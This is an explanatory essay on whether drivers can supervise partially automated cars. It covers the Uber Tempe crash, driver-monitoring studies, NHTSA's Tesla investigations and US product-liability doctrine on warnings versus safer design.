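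The improved system in the table makes driving safer, but drivers may still be unable to do what the manual tells them to. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would encounter a failure about once every two and a half years, and would have little chance in between to discover that they were likely to miss the next one. If a crash leads to a dispute over whether the driver should have intervened, the low overall crash rate is evidence that the product is good, but it is very little evidence of whether an ordinary careful person would have caught that failure.

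The driver also prevents far fewer crashes with the improved system, 0.3 in every 1,000 hours compared with eight under the earlier one. An automatic brake that stopped half of the remaining crashes would prevent as many as raising the driver's detection rate from 30% to 65%, and the maker probably knows more about building such a brake than about making drivers more vigilant.

### From looking away to taking over

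A driver who relies on a system can look away for longer without anything bad happening. Meanwhile, the driver loses track of where other road users are and what they are about to do, which researchers call situation awareness. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) describes the same process among pilots. Long stretches of uneventful monitoring can make them disengage and gradually lose situation awareness. Pilots flying alone may not notice their own decline.

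To take over, a person who has looked away must look back, work out what is happening, choose what to do and do it. An alarm can prompt the first step, but the person still needs time for the others. Fatigue also makes the alarm less dependable, because mentally tired people have less attention for detecting unexpected sounds.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a self-driving Volvo SUV for Uber on an 11-mile test loop in Tempe. Uber's experimental system did all the driving. Vasquez had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and take control in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the loop in autonomous mode 73 times. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

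NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its cabin camera.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
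| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, while Vasquez had about one. Earlier in the drive, she took manual control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. She may have been in no hurry then, so she might have been able to react faster. But a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 200 feet in three seconds, so a takeover that slow could easily have been too late for Herzberg even if an alarm had sounded earlier.

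Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

This is an unusually detailed record of a supervisor's attention on a real road, but it covers one employee on one evening. It can't show how long car owners typically look away, or whether their glances get longer with experience. The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on Level 2 automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Like aviation incident records, crash investigations are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. Sharpe and colleagues want researchers to study, among other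 things, how quickly people disengage from a car that rarely fails.

### What Uber left to its operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account streamed a television programme for the whole drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

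The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she chose to put on a television programme, which seems different from a lapse by someone trying hard to watch a clock. Her distraction can be both a choice and an effect of automation, because people are more likely to break a clear rule, as she did, when the car has driven itself successfully dozens of times.

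Uber also had reason to expect it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Uber found these violations in cabin videos, which it checked infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so there may have been others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award a few months earlier.

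Uber had removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each test car to monitor its path and record unusual events. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its standard system turned on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly.

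Uber's replacement was less capable in some respects. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions. When it finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms and to give the operator a chance to take over. But the system didn't sound its alarm until the second had passed, so it gave Vasquez no warning during the time meant for her to take over.

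The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages.

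### Who was prosecuted

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County. Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune* that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

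Vasquez's case took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to Houck in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

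At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when", NHPR reported. The prosecutor had the stronger case about Vasquez herself, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. That makes her an imperfect example of what critics of automation call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a larger system's failure. But her lawyer was right about the programme. Uber was running 40 test cars from Tempe with one supervisor in each, and had already caught several supervisors using their phones.

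Before the Tempe crash, Uber already banned operators from using phones and clearly instructed them to watch the road. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited test speeds to 25 mph. It had also changed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

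## Whether attention monitoring and limits on use make drivers supervise

Uber could put a second employee back in each test car, but a carmaker with millions of customers has to rely on cabin sensors, alerts, and software that restricts when and where people can use a feature. Unlike a printed warning, these measures operate while the person is driving. Their effectiveness depends partly on what the sensors detect, and none of the sensors detects attention directly.

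### What the sensors detect

The simplest driver monitoring systems measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel usually exerts some, so a lack of torque suggests that nobody is holding it. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains how Autopilot used torque in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. If the sensor registered too little for a short time, the car displayed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could end the alert by turning the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. Otherwise the car began escalating visual and audible alarms. As a last resort it slowed to a stop, switched Autopilot off and locked the driver out of it for the rest of the trip.

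Torque sensing gives false alerts and can miss distracted drivers. In an IIHS experiment with this car, about half of the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Someone who holds the wheel firmly while reading a phone may never get an alert.

A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect phone reading by tracking where the head and eyes are pointing. It works less well if the driver covers it, if the cabin is dark, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked in September 2026 whether US regulators had evaluated Tesla's safeguards in such conditions, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas,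 17 of them from 2026. Some of the videos may have been staged, and 43 is a tiny number compared with the millions of Teslas on the road. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring failed to deal with sleeping drivers, who should be the easiest inattentive drivers to detect.

A camera that tracked gaze perfectly would still pass some drivers who were supervising poorly. Mackworth's participants missed skips of the clock hand even with nothing else to look at. Similarly, a driver can face the road while thinking about something else and notice a stopped lorry two seconds late. Another may see the car drifting but wait to find out whether it will correct itself, because their criterion for stepping in, meaning how sure they must be that something is wrong, is too high.

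IIHS is nevertheless right to want carmakers to use cameras, since a driver who isn't looking at the road has almost no chance of seeing a hazard. To earn a good rating for its safeguards, a system must monitor both gaze and hand position and give visual and audible alerts when the driver's attention leaves the road. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) covered 14 systems from nine brands and rated one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says* reported that Alexandra Mueller, who led the development of the ratings, said many systems lacked reminders early and forceful enough to "rouse a driver whose mind is wandering". Carmakers have had more than two years to improve their systems since those ratings, so they are a poor guide to what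 is on sale now.

### What drivers learn from reminders

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Model 3 and recorded how they drove for a month. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated.

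Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. They also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than at first, both during alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. After an alert stopped, they took their hands off again sooner.

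These drivers had learned to satisfy a torque sensor, but a maker that looked only at the escalations would conclude that they had become much better supervisors. Mueller, the study's lead author, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but wanted safeguards that would turn the change into attentive driving. A camera would be harder to satisfy without looking up, although drivers could presumably learn to satisfy it by glancing at the road every few seconds.

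The experiment had no group that used Autopilot without reminders, so it can't show whether the reminders made drivers more attentive. They may well have, since a driver who hears an alarm every three miles is at least unlikely to fall asleep. The lockout seems to have done little to change the behavior of one driver, who accounted for 12 of the 16 times that someone ignored the whole sequence and lost access to Autopilot.

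IIHS and AgeLab also studied 29 volunteers, each of whom drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers compared three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had a newer version of the attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS had enrolled only people who drove a lot on highways for that group, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer reminders were worse.

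IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports similar results from an earlier study of Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. These studies were small and used older cars, but in all of them supervision tended to get worse as drivers became familiar with the system, and none found that reminders prevented this.

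### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its staff's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The staff excluded crashes that were another driver's fault, were unrelated to Autopilot or could not be assessed, among others, which left 467. Thirteen of these were fatal, and NHTSA recorded 14 deaths.

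In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators also had data on drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

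These drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". This is the most direct evidence that a driver can pass a monitoring test without supervising, though crash investigations can't show how often that happens. NHTSA had also compared Tesla with other makers, and called it an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with few limits on the system's use. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when the driver overcame the resistance. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. Tesla's design therefore discouraged the small corrections that would have kept a driver involved.

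On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, it included extra checks when drivers used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

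On the day it published its findings on Autopilot, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. It gave its reasons in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, and Tesla had told it that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse that part. Drivers who don't want to pay attention can therefore avoid that part of the safeguard.

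Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the remedy failed, because nobody expected it to prevent every crash. A test by NHTSA is more informative. When the cabin camera was obscured, its staff found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with the update and cars without it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of this inquiry.

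### When the driver has too little warning

The newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD). They raise a problem that driver monitoring can't solve, which is that a driver may be watching and still not know that the car needs help.

In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras, so Tesla gave it a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, this system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

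NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. This stage typically precedes a recall, and the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. One question was about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who has stopped looking at the screen is less likely to notice an alert without a chime.

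NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every activity that is acceptable while using FSD. Tesla has said that drivers must be "fully attentive" with their hands on the wheel, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has made the question harder to answer. When somebody on X asked whether they could text while using a new version of FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD on and suggesting that a nap might be possible. A driver who believes Musk will treat an attention alert as a nuisance rather than a reminder of a duty.

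In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of FSD for running red lights and entering opposing lanes. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. In at least some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove into the intersection. A driver who had watched it stop correctly would have had good reason to relax. NHTSA is asking whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, whether they happen too suddenly for anyone to correct. It sent Tesla questions in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA, 2025). Neither FSD investigation appears to have led to a recall so far.

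### Restricting where people use a system, and what makers call it

A maker can also prevent people from using a feature outside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which it was designed. According to the Associated Press (2024), safety advocates have long argued that Autopilot was designed only for limited-access highways. In July 2023 a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, killing one person. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, the system would not have been driving, whether or not the person was attentive.

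A limit on use reduces the number of failures that a supervisor has to catch, so it works even if supervision doesn't improve, whereas monitoring has to change what people do. A limit may make people less attentive on the roads where they can still use the system, because failures there will be rarer, but the earlier calculations suggest that the reduction in failures often outweighs the loss of attention.

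Limits also deny the feature to careful drivers as well as careless ones, and it might have helped on some of the excluded roads. In the recall, Tesla chose to add extra checks on other roads rather than ban its use there. It has since promoted FSD by saying that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

A system's name might affect drivers' attention before they get into the car. NHTSA thought that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words such as "assist" and "team". Tesla added "Supervised" to FSD's name after accusations from California regulators, and Osmonbekov links to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement of a finding that Tesla had violated state law. The finding concerns what Tesla told customers, so it isn't evidence that drivers watch the road more carefully under the new name. One word would probably not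 make much difference to someone whose car has driven well for months, but a misleading name could matter a lot to a new owner with no experience of the system.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Whether drivers supervise would matter less if cars with these systems crashed less often. Tesla maintains that they do, and in one of the posts that NHTSA has questioned, it wrote that using FSD "makes it even safer". IIHS regards partial automation as a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. The NTSB said in April 2026 that hands-free systems do not improve safety, according to a Claims Journal headline.

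Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA calculated that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment, and found that Tesla doesn't learn of every severe crash, because the car may have no mobile signal or its antenna may be damaged. These gaps make Tesla's figures a poor measure of how often its cars crash. They might not distort a comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off, if the same share of crashes was uncounted in both groups.

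That comparison has a different flaw, because drivers don't use the system on a random selection of roads. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and the system changes neither rate.

| | Motorway share of miles | City share of miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| System off | 40% | 60% | 2.8 |

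The system appears to cut crashes by more than half even though it has no effect. A fair comparison would at least match the type of road, and preferably also the weather, time of day, car and driver. It would also have to account for drivers who switch the system off when conditions get difficult, because the riskiest miles are then counted as manual driving. To prevent a related problem, NHTSA counts a crash in its visibility investigation if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash began.

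Tesla's critics sometimes compare unlike things too. Osmonbekov reports that the company's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. But that average includes long motorway trips, so a fleet in one city should have more crashes per mile. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample for estimating a rate.

Counts of fatal crashes also need care, because a report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them. An attention alert wouldn't have helped in one Texas case, in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360 reported in *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot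 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Approval in Europe

UN Regulation No. 171 governs the approval of systems like FSD in Europe. It requires cars to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if the driver is not. This makes monitoring a condition of sale, whereas NHTSA has mostly dealt with Tesla's monitoring after crashes.

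*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Europe had approved FSD by September 2026, based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. While the file stays sealed, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla showed that its monitoring keeps drivers attentive, or only that the alerts come when they should. The IIHS experiment shows that alerts can come when they should and still leave drivers inattentive.

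### How much of the gap monitoring could close

Nobody has yet measured the most important effect of monitoring, which is how many more of a system's errors drivers catch because of it. But NHTSA's figures on frontal crashes allow a rough estimate of how often an alert would come in time. Suppose a driver looks away just as a hazard becomes visible, and a camera triggers an alert three seconds later. If the driver takes another three seconds to respond, as the Model 3 drivers did on average, six seconds have passed. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 17% of the crashes and at least five in 54%, so the alert would come early enough to be useful in somewhere between 17% and 54% of them.

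The true figure could be higher, because some drivers will have looked away well before the hazard appeared and would get the alert sooner. It could also be lower, because nudging a wheel is easier than working out what is happening and braking, and a gaze alert doesn't help people who were already facing the road. This monitoring is worth having, since even the lower figure would mean fewer people hurt, but a large share of those crashes would still involve drivers who got the alert too late or not at all.

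A good camera should be best at preventing sleep and long spells of looking at a phone, provided that drivers can't easily defeat it and the car slows down if they don't respond. It helps less with short glances away from the road, and that benefit may shrink as drivers learn the timing of its warnings. It helps least with drivers who look at the road without taking it in, though Tesla's instruction to "always pay attention" applies to them too.

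## When the law lets a warning stand in for a safer design

A driver who crashes after trusting a driver-assistance system too much can sue, arguing that a better camera or a stricter lockout would have prevented the crash. The carmaker will almost certainly reply that the manual told the driver to pay attention. American courts have heard similar arguments for decades in cases about saws, tyres and heaters. Most no longer treat a warning as a complete defence to a claim of bad design, but a warning can still reduce the injured person's damages, and sometimes it defeats the claim.

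### From comment j to comment l

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. State judges often borrow their rules from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), sellers are liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if they took all possible care. Almost every state adopted the section within a few years, according to a survey in Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024).

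In an explanatory note, comment j, the drafters wrote that a seller who gives a warning may "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". A product that is safe when people follow its warning is therefore "not in defective condition, nor is it unreasonably dangerous". Read literally, this lets a manufacturer leave the guard off a saw and print "keep hands away from blade" on the side, no matter how many people ignore the warning or how cheap the guard would have been.

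Owen (2004) argues in *The Puzzle of Comment j* that courts misread the passage when they applied it this way. In his view, it covers only products whose dangers nobody can design away, such as food, alcohol, tobacco and medicines. A distiller can't make whisky that doesn't intoxicate and can only warn about it, but a saw manufacturer can make a saw safer by fitting a guard.

The institute abandoned comment j in its Third Restatement, completed in 1997. Under section 2(b), a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Under comment l, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so, and can't rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. Warnings may never reach some users, and others may be inattentive or not motivated enough to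 comply. If no safer design is reasonable, however, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

The drafters illustrated the rule with a worker who jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, loses his balance and gets his foot caught in the compactor. The manufacturer had painted a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. The worker can still claim that the truck needed a guard, because no warning could stop people from slipping. Inattention while driving is similar, since drivers don't decide to let their minds wander.

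### The exploding tyre

The best-known application of comment l is the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel when it exploded and injured him. Goodrich had put a red and yellow label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air by an explosion and a warning never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it during inflation. Martinez had seen the label and knew that mismatched sizes were dangerous, but he was leaning over the tyre anyway. He assumed that the wheel was 16 inches because a 16-inch tyre had just come off it.

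Martinez and his family argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. They did not claim that the warning was inadequate. One of Goodrich's experts testified that its bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch on a mismatched wheel, while a bead made from a single strand wound by computer would hold until at least 130. Firestone had described the weakness of the older bead in a 1955 patent application. General Tire began using the stronger bead in the same type of tyre in 1982, and Goodrich adopted it for its radial tyres in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez.

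The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation, plus punitive damages that an appeals court later struck out. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the rest, five to four. The majority refused to adopt comment j because, as the court had observed in an earlier case, people quite often fail to follow basic warnings. The majority treated the label as one factor for the jury to weigh against the evidence about the bead. At trial, a Goodrich engineer had agreed with the family's lawyer that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

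Justice Hecht, who wrote the dissent, also rejected comment j and thought that comment l had the law "about right". He objected that Goodrich's label left no significant risk for a better bead to remove. Martinez could have avoided the injury by not leaning over the tyre. The plaintiffs had introduced 34 other claims against Goodrich, but nearly all involved tyres without the picture. Hecht found only one other claimed injury from a tyre with a label like this one, although Goodrich had made thousands.

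That argument is serious, because a redesign can prevent little if a label already prevents almost every accident. But lawsuits are an incomplete count of injuries, and the majority gave no figure for what the stronger bead would have cost, so it is hard to tell which side's arithmetic was right. The majority decided only that a jury could find for a person who ignored a clear warning. Another jury could have found for Goodrich on the same evidence.

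Texas judges can still take such cases away from juries. In 2015 Hecht, by then chief justice, wrote the majority opinion in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, another case about a death and an allegedly unsafe design. The court threw out a large jury award and held that judges can sometimes decide the balance of risk and utility as a question of law, according to *Texas Supreme Court*, a note by Phillips and Shoebotham (2015) to their law firm's clients.

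### Two tests for a bad design

Courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, which grew out of section 402A, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at a reasonable cost and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, notes that manufacturers welcomed the requirement that plaintiffs prove an alternative design, and that the requirement was hotly contested.

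A warning can help the maker under the consumer-expectations test by lowering what people expect. Someone who has read that a car "can suddenly swerve" should be less surprised when it does. Advertising can raise expectations again. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), Ford argued that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car's roof. The Nevada Supreme Court disagreed and allowed juries to compare a product's performance with what people would reasonably expect after seeing the instructions, the warnings and the advertising. A Nevada jury could therefore consider Tesla's manual alongside the company's 2016 statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" (quoted in Robertson 2024, *Litigating Partial Autonomy*).

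Critics consider the consumer-expectations test vague and point out that consumers often don't know how safe a product could be. Its supporters answer that manufacturers hold most of the evidence about alternative designs. California's Supreme Court addressed that problem in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). It let plaintiffs use either test, and under risk-utility it made the manufacturer justify the design once the plaintiff had shown that the design caused the injury. The choice of test may matter less at trial than the dispute suggests. Clune cites a survey in which plaintiffs almost always offered an alternative design, even in states that didn't require one.

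Under the risk-utility test, a warning counts because it changes how much risk remains. A California appeals court made this point in *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), a case about a household cleaner containing hydrofluoric acid. The court thought nobody could sensibly judge the risk of a power saw while ignoring its instructions. It also wrote, in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that an adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but is only "one factor to be weighed in the balance" in a design-defect case.

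### A $50 camera

The risk-utility test resembles a formula that Judge Learned Hand used for negligence. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, *P* is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a carmaker could put a driver-monitoring camera in each of a million cars for $50 per car, or $50 million in total. If the cameras would prevent ten deaths over the life of the cars, and each death counts as a loss of $13 million, the benefit would be $130 million, or 2.6 times the cost, before counting injuries and wrecked cars. The cameras would be worth their cost even if they prevented only four deaths. Leaving them out would be hard to justify, whatever warnings the manual contained.

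The manual's warning does affect the figure of ten, because that figure has to count the deaths the camera would prevent among drivers who already have the warning.

| Deaths despite the warning | Deaths the camera would prevent | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | $130 million | $50 million |
| 3 | 2 | $26 million | $50 million |

If the warning works so well that only three people die, the test doesn't require the carmaker to fit a camera that would save two of them. The two sides are therefore arguing largely about how well the warning works. Comment j settled that question by assumption, while comment l leaves it open to evidence, including the kind psychologists have collected since Mackworth.

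A plaintiff must also show that the alternative design would not create equal or greater dangers. Goodrich argued that a stronger bead would let mismatched tyres leave the workshop and blow out on the road, but its expert had never heard of anyone being hurt that way. A carmaker might argue more plausibly that frequent false alerts teach drivers to ignore all alerts, or that a sudden lockout is dangerous in fast traffic. Under comment f, effects on price, repairs, appearance and consumer choice also count.

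The arithmetic is harder in court than in an example because each side's expert would have to estimate the deaths prevented. The result could depend heavily on which estimate the jury believed.

### What the user knew and did

Makers generally don't have to warn about dangers that everybody knows. In 1982 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that General Motors had no duty to tell mechanics that overtightening a wheel nut could break the bolt. Some courts also hold that an obvious danger can't be a design defect. Texas courts disagree. In one case described by FindLaw, a legal information site, the judges noted that a maker with no duty to warn of an obvious danger may still have a duty to make the product safer.

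A user's knowledge can also help the maker, because somebody who understands a danger and goes ahead has at least partly chosen it. But it matters exactly what the person knew. Martinez knew that mismatched tyres explode, but not that his was mismatched. Similarly, drivers know that an automated car makes mistakes, but not when it is about to make one.

Failing to read a warning mostly hurts plaintiffs who claim the warning was inadequate. Courts in many states presume that the user would have followed an adequate warning. This heeding presumption uses comment j's assumption in the plaintiff's favor. Some courts reject it, including those of Nevada and Montana, according to *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina*. Where it applies, makers can rebut it, and Martin (2012) lists cases in which they did so because the plaintiff admitted not looking at the label. In one, the plaintiff had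 not read the label on any cleaning product in three years at his job. An owner who never opened the manual will therefore struggle to argue that a clearer warning in it would have prevented the crash. The owner can still argue that the design should have included a camera, because a camera works whether or not the driver has read the manual.

Makers often describe the user's actions as misuse. At oral argument, Goodrich's lawyer called Martinez's mistake "an obvious misuse of the tire", according to the Texas Supreme Court's transcript of *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996). Misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could foresee it. LexPlug's *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* summarises a 1999 Texas case about a child who misused a disposable lighter. The court held that a lighter meant only for adults could still have a design defect if a safer design was available and the lighter failed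 the risk-utility test.

The law treats deliberate misuse differently. Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi mitre saw in 1995 and found that its guards stopped the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood. He took off the blade, undid four screws, removed the guards and put the blade back. After he had sawed this way for about twenty minutes, the blade flew off, partly amputated his thumb and cut his leg. Ryobi had given at least seven warnings against using the saw without its guards, and Hood admitted that he had read the manual and most of the labels. He said he thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade.

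Hood lost. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1999) held that Maryland law did not require Ryobi to predict that customers would violate clear and simple safety warnings. But he distinguished Hood's conduct from ordinary carelessness. "We are all afflicted with lapses of attention", he wrote, and a warning aimed only at carelessness should not excuse a maker from designing reasonable safeguards. He cited an earlier Maryland case in which Sears had sold a saw without blade guards, and the court found warnings such as "never leave tool running unattended" too vague to defeat the design claim.

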